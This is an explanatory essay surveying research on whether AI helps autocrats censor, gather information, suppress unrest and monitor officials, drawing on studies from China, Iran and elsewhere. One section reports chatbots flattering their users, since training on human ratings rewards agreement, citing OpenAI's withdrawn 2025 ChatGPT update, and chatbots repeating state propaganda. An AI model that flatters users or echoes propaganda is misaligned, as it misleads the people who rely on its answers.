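In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) disputes some writers' expectation that AI would solve the autocrat's information problem. He quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argued in 2018 that the desire to concentrate all information in one place had been the main handicap of twentieth-century autocracies and might become their decisive advantage. Farrell's best evidence against this view is a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang.

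In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases. He used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He approximated the country's automated censors with a Chinese social media company's model, which scores how politically sensitive a post is. The study first circulated in 2023, and the *American Journal of Political Science* published it in 2026.

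A censorship model learns from examples, but people who know that criticism is dangerous stop writing it or disguise it with puns and code words, so the training data contains very little open dissent. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) gives an example of how people learn to be careful. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about the conversation. The message disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. The company can train its software on that joke, but the user may avoid writing another.

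Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In his simulations, adding more Chinese posts brought only negligible improvements, presumably because the added posts were also cautious and had the same gaps.

The loss is greatest in a crisis. In the 2023 abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, Yang explains that this is when people reveal what they really think. The government most wants to remove what they write then, but the software has had no chance to learn the language they use. In 2022, for example, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words.

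Yang describes the loss of accuracy in his summaries of the study but doesn't give its size. Even a modest loss could matter in a crisis, though the number of posts might matter more. If people write 10,000 dangerous posts on a normal day and the censor misses 5%, 500 get through. If they write 200,000 in a crisis and the censor misses 15%, 30,000 get through, compared with 10,000 if it still missed only 5%.

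Censorship software may not miss new slogans for long, because human censors can label them and retrain it. Protesters benefit only if enough of them read posts containing the slogans before that happens.

### Borrowing data from freer countries

The remedy that worked best in Yang's experiment was adding text from outside China. According to Farrell, the model became significantly more accurate when Yang added Twitter posts by Chinese speakers on similar subjects. The model could then learn from the kind of language that people on Weibo avoid. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that this makes data from democracies useful for repression elsewhere.

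Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, thinks outside data is only a partial remedy. Weibo users' slang and code words differ from those on Western platforms, and he cites research in which outside data did not make up for the original loss. He advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly instead of in the codes common in China, so that censors cannot learn the codes from their posts.

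A government can find more outside text if its language is widely spoken abroad. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia. Autocracies whose citizens write in Spanish, French or English can draw on far more uncensored text. Cameroon's police might therefore have less trouble with missing data than China's, if they had the money and staff to use such a system.

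Newer models may also reduce the problem. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes China using large language models to automate censorship and improve surveillance. Because these models learn from enormous amounts of varied text, they can probably recognise many unfamiliar jokes about a leader from the context. But a Chinese model may itself be censored. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek refused to answer or made mistakes when she used it to analyse Chinese legal documents. A police analyst who asked it to summarise complaints about the party might have the same trouble, although Beijing could presumably order an uncensored version.

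Law explains that AI makes the first scan but human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases, and that leaked documents show a similar division of labour in the surveillance systems China exports. It is unclear whether AI has made the whole apparatus cheaper. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, about 12% more than its official military budget.

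Censorship software can give the police useful information even if it is mediocre at censoring. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined software sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions differed noticeably from those of human censors, but it was good at profiling users and sorting content on a large scale. Police who want a list of frequent complainers may not need the software to judge every post correctly.

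Yang's study is about recognising dangerous posts, which is easier than measuring public opinion. A censor has to deal only with what people write, but a ruler worried about a revolt also needs to know what the silent majority thinks. Better language models help much more with recognising dangerous posts than with measuring public opinion.

### When ignorance is dangerous to a ruler

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. He expected support, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

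Decades of repression had hidden people's anger from him, which looks like a clear example of the dictator's dilemma. But repression also gives a ruler the police and troops to stop a revolt, so it is unclear whether it makes him less safe overall. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when it does.

The model has two players, a ruler and an opposition, and neither knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see the public either express support or show discontent. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is a burden but always keeps him in power. The opposition sees his choice and decides whether to challenge him, which is also a burden. He loses power only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge.

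Repression has two effects. It makes mobilising cheaper, because the security forces are already on the payroll. It also makes public support less believable, because frightened people fake it. A popular ruler always sees support, while an unpopular one sees it with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If the chance that the ruler is popular was *p* beforehand, then after a show of support it becomes:

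*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the ruler is popular, holding power is worth 1 to either side, and mounting a challenge reduces the opposition's payoff by 0.3. The opposition will then challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular. The table uses invented figures for three levels of repression.

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler sees support (*q*) | Cost of mobilising | Chance he is popular after a show of support | What happens after a show of support | Overall chance of keeping power |
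|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.8 | 77% | He does not mobilise, and nobody challenges him | 100% |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5 | 57% | He does not mobilise, and the opposition challenges him | 70% |
| High | 90% | 0.1 | 43% | He mobilises, and nobody challenges him | 100% |

If the public shows discontent, the ruler knows he is unpopular, so he mobilises and survives. When people appear to support him, he can't tell whether they are pretending. In the medium case, mobilising would then leave him with 0.5 for certain, while doing nothing gives him a 57% chance of keeping the full value of power, so he does nothing. He loses power if he is unpopular (a 60% chance) and the public hides it (a 50% chance), which happens 30% of the time.

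The dilemma can therefore bring the ruler down, but in this example only at the medium level of repression. At the high level he sometimes pays for troops he did not need, but he never falls. At the low level the opposition believes the public's support, so he is safe even when that support is fake. Low repression is still not his best choice, because mobilising whenever discontent shows is expensive. After subtracting those costs, his expected payoff is 0.62 from low repression, 0.55 from medium and 0.90 from high.

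Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the dilemma is partly about what the opposition believes. A ruler can influence that with an election that he tilts but might still lose. With the medium figures, his best option is an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57% of the time if he is not. A victory raises the opposition's estimate of the chance that he is popular from 57% to 70%, which is just enough to deter a challenge. Holding the election raises his chance of keeping power from 57% to 82%. He may then become more repressive, since the election partly makes up for the lack of trust in what frightened people say.

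The model does not include AI, but it is easy to add. Suppose a surveillance system told the medium ruler, and nobody else, whether he was really popular, and the opposition knew he had it. He could then save his troops for when he needed them. He would still occasionally bluff by leaving them in their barracks when he did need them, so the opposition would sometimes call his bluff. In the model, this change raises his chance of keeping power after a show of support from 57% to about 88%.

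AI could protect the ruler even better without giving him any information. If it reduced the cost of mobilising from 0.5 to 0.4, he would do best to mobilise every time, however poor his information, and he would never fall.

All these results assume that the security forces carry out their orders once the ruler mobilises them. Ceaușescu's troops fired on protesters in Bucharest on the night after his speech, but the army changed sides the next day. He would have learned about the crowd's hostility from an accurate opinion poll, but he might have learned nothing about his generals' loyalty.

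### Believing their own propaganda

AI could also make a ruler more confident in wrong information. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that machine learning may give autocracies "a false appearance of consensus" and hide divisions in society until it is too late. Machine learning systems adjust to feedback from the world, so they go wrong when the feedback is wrong. Democracies have this problem too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can point out the mistakes. Farrell expects the problem to be much worse where few people dare to do so.

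A ministry might, for example, use a model to find which provincial policies keep people content, and measure contentment by how few complaints they make. One governor arrests people who complain, and complaints in his province fall by half. The model rates his policies the most successful, so the ministry recommends them to other governors. They also start arresting people who complain, complaints fall across the country, and the next year's data seem to confirm the model's rating. The figures are all accurate, but the ministry has wrongly taken fewer complaints to mean that people are more content.

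Governments can deceive themselves without computers. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took its share of grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

Putkaradze's mathematical model describes how such deception might grow. It assumes that advisers never become more honest and that they distort more as the country's problems get worse. In the model, the dictator governs effectively for a few months to a year, and then the country deteriorates over many years while he believes he is governing reasonably well. The model matches Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but that is only 13 annual figures from one country, and many other explanations could probably match them too.

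Officials can now mislead a ruler by adding information as well as withholding it. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, describe long-standing suspicions that China's 50-cent army has as many as two million people posing as ordinary citizens. Weibo reported 50,000 government-affiliated accounts in 2012, and a later estimate put the number of active ones at 600,000. Analysts in Beijing who used Weibo to measure the public mood without removing those accounts would partly be measuring the work of government employees. They could ask every local office to list its accounts, but an office that writes fake praise for its own boss has little reason to do so.

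Chatbots can also repeat a government's propaganda back to it, because they are trained partly on state media. Waight and colleagues found signs of this in a test of 6,051 prompts. Fortune (2026) reports that the models tested included GPT-4o and two Claude models as well as the older GPT-3.5. If a minister in a country without a free press asks a chatbot in his own language how well the government is doing, the answer may be based partly on the government's own propaganda.

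Censorship may also keep officials from getting useful answers from AI. During protests in China in August 2025 over a bullying case, Weibo blocked searches about the incident, and China Media Project described chatbots as another, less visible form of information control. An official elsewhere in China who relied on such a chatbot could have been as badly informed as the public.

### Do chatbots flatter dictators?

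Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers they agree with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the update made the chatbot too flattering. A president who asks how to extend his popular reforms may receive a detailed plan, with no mention that the reforms might be unpopular.

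There is little evidence so far that this has misled any ruler, and a ruler can guard against it in ways that work less well with human advisers. He can ask the chatbot for the strongest case against his plan, or describe the plan as someone else's. A general who receives the same request knows whose plan it is and how its last critic was treated. A vain ruler may not want to hear the case against his plan, but honest advisers would not help him much either.

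Flattery is probably a smaller problem than bad data, because even a completely frank chatbot cannot report discontent that nobody has recorded. If an aide writes the questions and summarises the answers for the ruler, the aide can also filter out bad news, as can the engineers who run the system.

### Pollution monitors that bypass officials

AI and other automation can help a ruler most when they remove a dishonest official from the process. China's air pollution monitors are the best example. Local governments used to be able to influence the readings they sent to Beijing, and they had reasons to make the air look cleaner. In the early 2010s the central government began automating the monitors, which made the readings much harder to alter.

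Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a type of fine dust, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. A new monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so if the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Poor equipment, rather than deliberate lies, could explain part of the gap. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the old figures had probably misled the public as well as the central government.

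These monitors are networked sensors and do not need AI. AI can extend the same approach to things that no simple sensor can measure, for example by searching satellite images for illegal building, failed crops or factories that are running when they should be closed. Rulers can then check a county official's harvest report against images that the official cannot edit.

Officials can tamper with monitoring equipment. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors to make the readings look better, and a court later sent them to prison. Inspectors can detect such tampering by comparing the readings with those from another monitor nearby. Officials who can no longer fake air quality may instead exaggerate figures that aren't collected automatically, such as employment.

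Better measurements help only if the ruler wants to act on them. The Chinese government had made reducing pollution a national priority, but a president whose relatives own the power stations might prefer not to measure the pollution.

### Corruption and protest on Weibo

Social media can also help a ruler find out what officials are doing. Qin, Strömberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They were surprised to find millions of posts that discussed protests and strikes or explicitly alleged corruption, because China was supposed to censor such subjects strictly. The posts about protests helped predict particular events, and the allegations helped predict which officials would later face corruption charges.

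That result is compatible with Yang's because the risk people take depends on what they write. Someone who accuses a county official of stealing usually wants Beijing to know, unlike someone who wants to overthrow the Communist Party. Repression therefore hides plans against the ruler much more than it hides complaints about his subordinates.

Beijing may also have left some of these posts online on purpose. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a government that limits its own censorship to stay informed. If it deleted every complaint, it would have to guess where trouble was coming from.

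There is more than one possible reason that the posts predicted corruption charges. The officials may have been corrupt, and the posts may have exposed them. Or party leaders may have already wanted to get rid of certain officials and used the complaints as an excuse. The posts were useful to the leaders in either case, but only in the first would the leaders have learned who was corrupt.

Qin and colleagues also found that places with more Weibo use had more strikes and protests, though not more large-scale conflicts. A ruler might accept some small protests in exchange for early warning of bigger ones. The posts in the study come from an unusually open period. In September 2013, China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for defamatory posts that others shared 500 times. A rule like that also frightens people who accuse officials truthfully, because they can seldom prove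 what they say.

### Why loyalty is harder to measure than smog

The evidence suggests that AI can improve a ruler's information about physical facts and his officials' behavior, but that it reveals much less about whether people are privately loyal to him.

Loyalty is harder for software to assess than pollution or theft, partly because software needs correct answers to learn from. Engineers can check a pollution estimate against a second monitor, and prosecutors can check an allegation of theft against bank records. A soldier's loyalty becomes clear only when he receives an order he might refuse. Most soldiers never receive one, and a ruler whose soldiers refuse may lose power before he can retrain the software.

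Rulers can use AI to infer some of what people won't say from what they do. Someone who praises the president in public may still watch opposition videos at night or move his savings abroad, and a system that combined such records could identify many unhappy people. It might also reveal that two generals who claim to dislike each other meet every week. Few earlier rulers had so much information of this kind. But many people who dislike a ruler never act against him, and some who betray him were content until they got a better offer.

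Loyalty also depends on what other people do. If the boss of the ten employees who applauded a bad plan had secretly learned their opinions, he would have known the plan was unpopular, but not which day a bad mood would lead the boldest of them to object. Similarly, a colonel may not know himself whether he would fire on a crowd, because that depends on whether he thinks the other colonels would.

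## Does AI surveillance reduce unrest?

Police may be able to discourage a protest by using face recognition to identify who came to the last one, even if they don't know what people privately think. The most careful evidence on whether this works comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared police purchases with local unrest.

The study's record of unrest comes from a database that uses software to pick out events in news reports. It lists 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to start a boycott.

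To measure how much AI the police had, the researchers searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other security bodies. One of these, from 2018, required a firm to supply police in Heilongjiang province with a system covering at least 30 million people. Such firms may also sell the police ordinary equipment, so the count is only a rough measure.

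Police bought more face recognition technology after unrest in their prefecture (the level of government below a province). When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures typically vary, they bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

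### Using the weather to separate cause from coincidence

Places with more unrest buy more face recognition, so simply comparing them with places that buy less would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but does not depend on what the police have bought.

The researchers started with 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, from 260 weather stations. They used a statistical program to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. From these, they estimated how much unrest to expect from each prefecture's weather in each quarter. They could then check whether weather equally favourable to unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

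One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. If such weather would bring 20 extra incidents to a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, it would bring about 15 to one with a standard deviation more. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

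The estimate for face recognition alone is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. It also measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. In average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI had at most about 0.15 fewer incidents a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4. That comparison probably understates the benefit to the police, since places that expect trouble buy more AI, but it is a reason not to read the main result as a 25% fall in all unrest. *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) notes that the researchers say they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

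Beraja and colleagues found no clear sign that AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies was associated with less unrest. It should have been if governments that buy AI have calmer citizens because those governments are richer or better run. Beraja and colleagues also found that a prefecture's past unrest did not change how it responded to the weather.

Censorship is harder to rule out. The police forces with the most AI may also be the best at keeping incidents out of the news. If they hid a quarter of incidents, the database would show the same one-quarter drop even if the technology had prevented nothing. Beraja and colleagues reply that they got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably do not treat alike. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

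A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. It used software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without it seemed only to move protests. They discouraged gatherings within 200 metres, some of which may have shifted a block or two away. The comparison between cities is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the weather method. But both studies suggest that cameras matter mainly when software can identify the people they film.

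There is fairly good evidence that face recognition has reduced small, local unrest in China, but it cannot show whether the technology would do so in a country with fewer police to act on the results. *AI-tocracy* also covers only the technology of the 2010s, before police could use language models to read messages. Since the Communist Party stayed in power throughout, the study cannot show whether the technology helped keep it there.

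### How unrest helps AI firms

Unrest also brought business to face recognition companies. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Over the next two years, those firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a 49% increase. About half were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts, and the researchers found no sign that competitors without contracts lost out.

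One likely reason is that police contracts give firms large amounts of government data, which they can use to train other products. This could create a cycle in which protests lead to police contracts, the contracts lead to better software, and the software makes later protests easier to prevent. However, the number of registered products is a poor measure of their quality. Beraja and colleagues also do not think that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

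### Why recorded protests still rose

Recorded protests in China later rose sharply, which may seem to conflict with the finding that face recognition reduces unrest. Freedom House, a US democracy group, has counted protests there since June 2022 in its China Dissent Monitor, using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media.

| Period | Recorded events | Change from a year earlier |
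|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,704 | |
| 2025 | 5,343 | up 44% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | down 45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | down 33% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026). The later figures come from *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) and from 吳 (2026), *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*, a Taiwanese news report on the following issue.

The two sets of findings cover different years. The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, and China's economy has since gone through a long property slump. Workers led 54% of the protests in the last quarter of 2025, mostly over unpaid wages, and property owners led another 22%. The government's own statistics also point to growing economic grievances. Workers filed 665,000 pay disputes with local labour offices in 2024, up from 109,000 in 2007.

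Face recognition probably frightens labour protesters less than it frightens dissidents. A builder who wants his back pay has little reason to hide his identity, because his employer already knows his name and he wants officials to notice him. He is still at risk from the police, though. Freedom House found some kind of repression in at least a quarter of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13% in 2023.

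Protests can also increase while surveillance is preventing some of them. Suppose a region has 1,000 protests a year, and an economic slump would double that number. If face recognition prevents a quarter of those 2,000 protests, observers will count 1,500 and report a 50% rise. To measure the effect of surveillance, they would need to know how many protests the region would have had without it. They can't learn this from China's national count, because there is no otherwise identical country without cameras to compare it with.

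The count also depends on how much the censors leave online. When Freedom House rechecked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, in January 2026, two-thirds had disappeared. Its researchers have to find such posts before censors delete them, and they now use a machine-learning program to help with the search. Better detection may therefore explain part of the long-term rise, although Freedom House attributes the growth in labour protests to the slower economy.

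The fall in 2026 is no better evidence that surveillance works. In February the government ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that this halved the number of protest posts on Douyin between March and June. The loss of that many posts could explain the entire 45% drop in recorded events, even if people protested as often as before.

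### Arrests in place of welfare

Surveillance can also change how a government keeps order. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts with a ruler who knows that some citizens are determined opponents but cannot tell which ones. He therefore spends money on services for everyone, so that people with milder complaints will not join the opponents. Once he can identify the opponents, arresting them becomes the cheaper option.

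In a hypothetical county with 20 committed organisers, each arrest costs the government 10,000 yuan. If only one arrest in ten catches an organiser, the police must arrest 200 people to catch all 20, which costs two million yuan. Spending one million on clinics and schools would be cheaper. If surveillance improves the police's accuracy to one in two, they need only 40 arrests, which cost 400,000 yuan, less than the clinics and schools.

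Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at places such as hotels and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, so constant differences between them would not affect the result. Public security spending rose between 3.6% and 11.6% more in the counties that had the system early, though some of that money may have paid for running it.

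Political arrests are a more direct test. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. Local security worries were not a major reason for choosing those places, and before the cameras were installed, arrests there had followed almost the same trend as elsewhere. Once the cameras were running, each pilot county recorded about 0.1 more political arrests a year. The average for all counties was 0.13, so the proportional increase was large, but it meant about one extra recorded arrest a year for every ten counties. The true number is probably higher, since outsiders never hear about many political prisoners.

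Over the same two phases, local governments with the systems provided less welfare and fewer other public services. Xu concludes that better information for a dictator leaves citizens worse off. It could also cause the dictator trouble later, since people who lose services have a new reason to complain, which arresting today's organisers doesn't remove.

These results are about digital surveillance in general. Much of the Golden Shield consisted of ordinary databases and cameras, and face recognition came later. Xu also measured arrests and spending rather than protests, so the study shows how local governments used better information but not whether it reduced unrest.

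By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer arresting more activists than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have caught most of them, or that the rest had learned to hide. Ordinary people may adapt as well. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue from Chinese evidence that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that this effect fades as people get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of breaking the rules. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can in some conditions encourage dissent by giving citizens something to coordinate around.

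### Crowds that nobody organised

Arresting organisers can't prevent protests that form without them. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 cases in China since 2024 in which harm to a child, an animal or another vulnerable victim brought hundreds of people onto the streets, often within hours.

In August 2025 a video of teenagers bullying a girl spread online in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province. Hundreds of residents gathered at the government building because they thought officials had responded too weakly. Police cracked down, and that evening thousands came out, some chanting "give us back democracy". In June 2026 a similar protest began in Chongqing over a man who had adopted cats and dogs and killed them. When police detained some protesters on the first day, more people joined, and crowds kept returning until a crackdown on the fourth morning.

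China probably has more surveillance cameras and face recognition than any other country, but they did not stop the protests in Jiangyou or the White Paper protests of 2022. The police could use them afterwards to identify the protesters, which may have discouraged some from protesting again. But the people of Jiangyou, like many of the White Paper protesters, had no plan that the police could have discovered beforehand.

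### Iran's cameras and the uprising of January 2026

In Iran, far more people have broken the headscarf rule than the state can punish. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf. Months of nationwide protests followed, and human rights groups estimate that security forces killed more than 500 people.

The government then turned to technology to enforce the dress code. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women without headscarves. United Nations investigators later described the use of drones and an app that let approved users report the number plates of cars carrying unveiled women.

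By mid-June 2023, according to a police spokesman, the police had sent almost a million text messages warning of dress code violations in cars. They had confiscated about 2,000 cars, or one for every 500 warnings. Many women continued to go out without headscarves. The system evidently identified many violators, but punishing so many people would have taken far more officers and court time, and might have set off another revolt. Each woman's chance of serious punishment fell as more women disobeyed.

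Surveillance did not prevent a much larger uprising either. In late December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting the currency's collapse, and the protests spread across the country. On 8 January 2026, authorities cut off the internet, and that night and the next, security forces fired on crowds on a huge scale.

The number of dead is still in dispute. Iran's government put it at 3,117, including members of the security forces. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency confirmed about 7,000 deaths and was still examining thousands of other reports. Some news organisations, citing Iranian health officials, reported 30,000 or more. The internet shutdown and pressure on victims' families made an independent count very difficult. Even the government's figure is about six times the estimate for the 2022 protests.

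The killing ended the uprising, and the government survived. The cameras may have helped the police find protesters afterwards, and they may have prevented smaller protests in earlier years without anyone knowing, so a single uprising does not prove that they were useless. But when huge crowds came out, the government relied on an internet shutdown and on armed men willing to shoot. No study has yet shown AI surveillance preventing an uprising on that scale.

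### Do regimes last longer?

Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships between 2001 and 2017 to see whether digital repression reduces protest and helps regimes survive. They used expert ratings to build an index of digital repression from six practices: censoring, monitoring, and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and replacing popular platforms with state-controlled ones.

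The researchers compared each dictatorship with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries such as Cuba and Kazakhstan would not distort the result. They also matched protests with the previous year's level of digital repression, because same-year figures could confuse cause and effect. In Tunisia, for example, digital repression fell sharply in 2011 because protesters had overthrown the government, but same-year figures could make it look as if low repression had allowed the protests. The researchers also accounted for population, the leader's time in office, the state's technical capacity and how much people used online media.

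Protest was less likely after digital repression increased. In Cambodia, for example, the government temporarily blocked Facebook during protests over the 2013 election, set up a team to monitor the internet and gave itself more control over telecommunications companies. Recorded protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used violence against the protesters, so technology may explain only part of the decline. Across all the dictatorships, more digital repression was associated with more torture and imprisonment, which fits Xu's finding that surveillance leads to more arrests.

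The result for survival was much weaker. Dictatorships with more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily have been due to chance.

Digital repression could still have a modest effect, because regimes fall too rarely for a study of this length to detect one. Suppose researchers follow 80 dictatorships for 17 years, and half of them use a lot of digital repression. With a 3% yearly risk of collapse, about 16 of the 40 regimes in each half will fall. If digital repression cuts that risk by a fifth, 13 or 14 of the regimes that use it heavily will fall, compared with 16 of the others. That would be an important benefit to the rulers, but chance alone often produces a gap that large.

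The index is also a poor measure of AI. Only one of its six parts is about watching citizens, and a government can score highly by repeatedly shutting down the internet, which requires no AI. So there is still no good evidence that AI surveillance makes regimes last longer.

Fewer small protests may not make a ruler safer. Wage protests seldom threaten a government, and a ruler who prevents them without paying the workers loses an early warning while the workers are still angry. If more of them later protest than the police can arrest, his survival will depend mainly on whether his soldiers obey him.

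## Can AI replace the people a ruler depends on?

Rulers face a trade-off between loyalty and competence that leads them to pick mediocre subordinates, because able ones are more dangerous. In *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2026), the political scientist Gunitsky and the security expert Schneier describe two ways AI could ease this trade-off. A ruler could use AI to watch his subordinates more closely or to replace them.

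Closer watching would help a ruler to employ competent generals, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a competent general is worth 10 to the ruler and a mediocre one is worth 6. The ruler would lose 50 in a successful coup, and the competent general has a 20% chance of carrying one out, against 2% for the mediocre one. After allowing for that risk, the competent general is worth 0 and the mediocre one is worth 5. If AI helped the ruler stop half of all plots, he would still slightly prefer the mediocre general, by 5.5 to 5. If it helped him stop 60% of them, he would prefer the competent one, by 6 to 5.6.

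Monitoring therefore has to be fairly good before a ruler can safely employ able subordinates. It also has to avoid flagging loyal ones, since a general who learns that the software has flagged him may strike first.

### China's Zero Trust system

China began using AI to watch its own officials in 2012, with a system that its researchers called Zero Trust. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post (*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*) that it could search more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' social relationships. Futurism's *Did it work too well?* adds that it used bank, property and construction records, as well as satellite data, to find signs of corruption such as suspicious money transfers.

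Zero Trust helped to catch 8,721 officials in the 30 counties and cities that used it, an average of about 290 in each place, or roughly 40 a year. Nobody knows how many of them ordinary inspectors would have caught anyway. According to Gunitsky, the system flagged them for embezzlement and nepotism. Those offences leave traces in bank accounts and staff lists, but a plot between two colonels may not.

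Local governments began to cut the system back in 2019. Gunitsky thinks it had probably worked too well for the bureaucrats it monitored, who pressured their governments to drop it. A researcher on the project suggested more mildly that officials might not "feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Either way, the officials under surveillance got the system switched off, which suggests that Beijing could not run it without them.

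A ruler might not want to catch every thief anyway. Letting supporters steal is one way to reward them, and he can use records of their thefts against them if they turn on him. He might prefer a system that reported all the corruption to him but only some of it to prosecutors.

China's leaders have kept pursuing the idea. China Daily (2026) reports that the party's top anti-corruption body is stepping up its use of AI and big data, and Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, describes investigators using tools such as DeepSeek. *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, from Hong Kong's The Standard, reports that authorities in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, a manager of state-owned assets, in January 2025 after AI flagged possible misconduct in the bidding for several public projects. Investigators found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan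 from bidders to bribe members of the committees that chose the winners. A local anti-corruption official said there were too many bids for his staff to look at every project.

The same tools could also identify honest officials who resist abuses of power. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist partly because politicians cannot see everything they do. An official who thinks an order is illegal can delay it for a month by pretending to have lost the file. AI can combine records from systems that used to be separate, so a leader could notice that the same official's files always go missing. Officials can falsify the records, but that takes effort and carries its own risks.

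Better monitoring of officials seems the more realistic of the two ideas, at least for now. But it works best against slowness and theft, and the most dangerous subordinates are often neither slow nor corrupt.

### Generated presenters and automated ministries

In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said that a growing number of RT's presenters were not real people and that AI had generated their faces and voices. She was pleased that they "don't need a salary or insurance" and that the police would never search their homes.

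The evidence for how far RT has gone in using generated presenters comes from Simonyan, one of Russia's chief propagandists. According to Schneier and Gunitsky, nobody has protested against the war on Russian television since Ovsyannikova, partly because of tighter security and general fear. Generated presenters are unlikely to explain the lack of protests in the two and a half years before Simonyan described them. They would not have stopped Ovsyannikova either, because she was an editor, and a studio with generated presenters still employs editors.

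Russia's digital development minister went much further in 2025, estimating at a forum in Moscow that AI could do the jobs of half the country's officials or slightly more.

The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the plan in April 2026, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as promising "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the agents.

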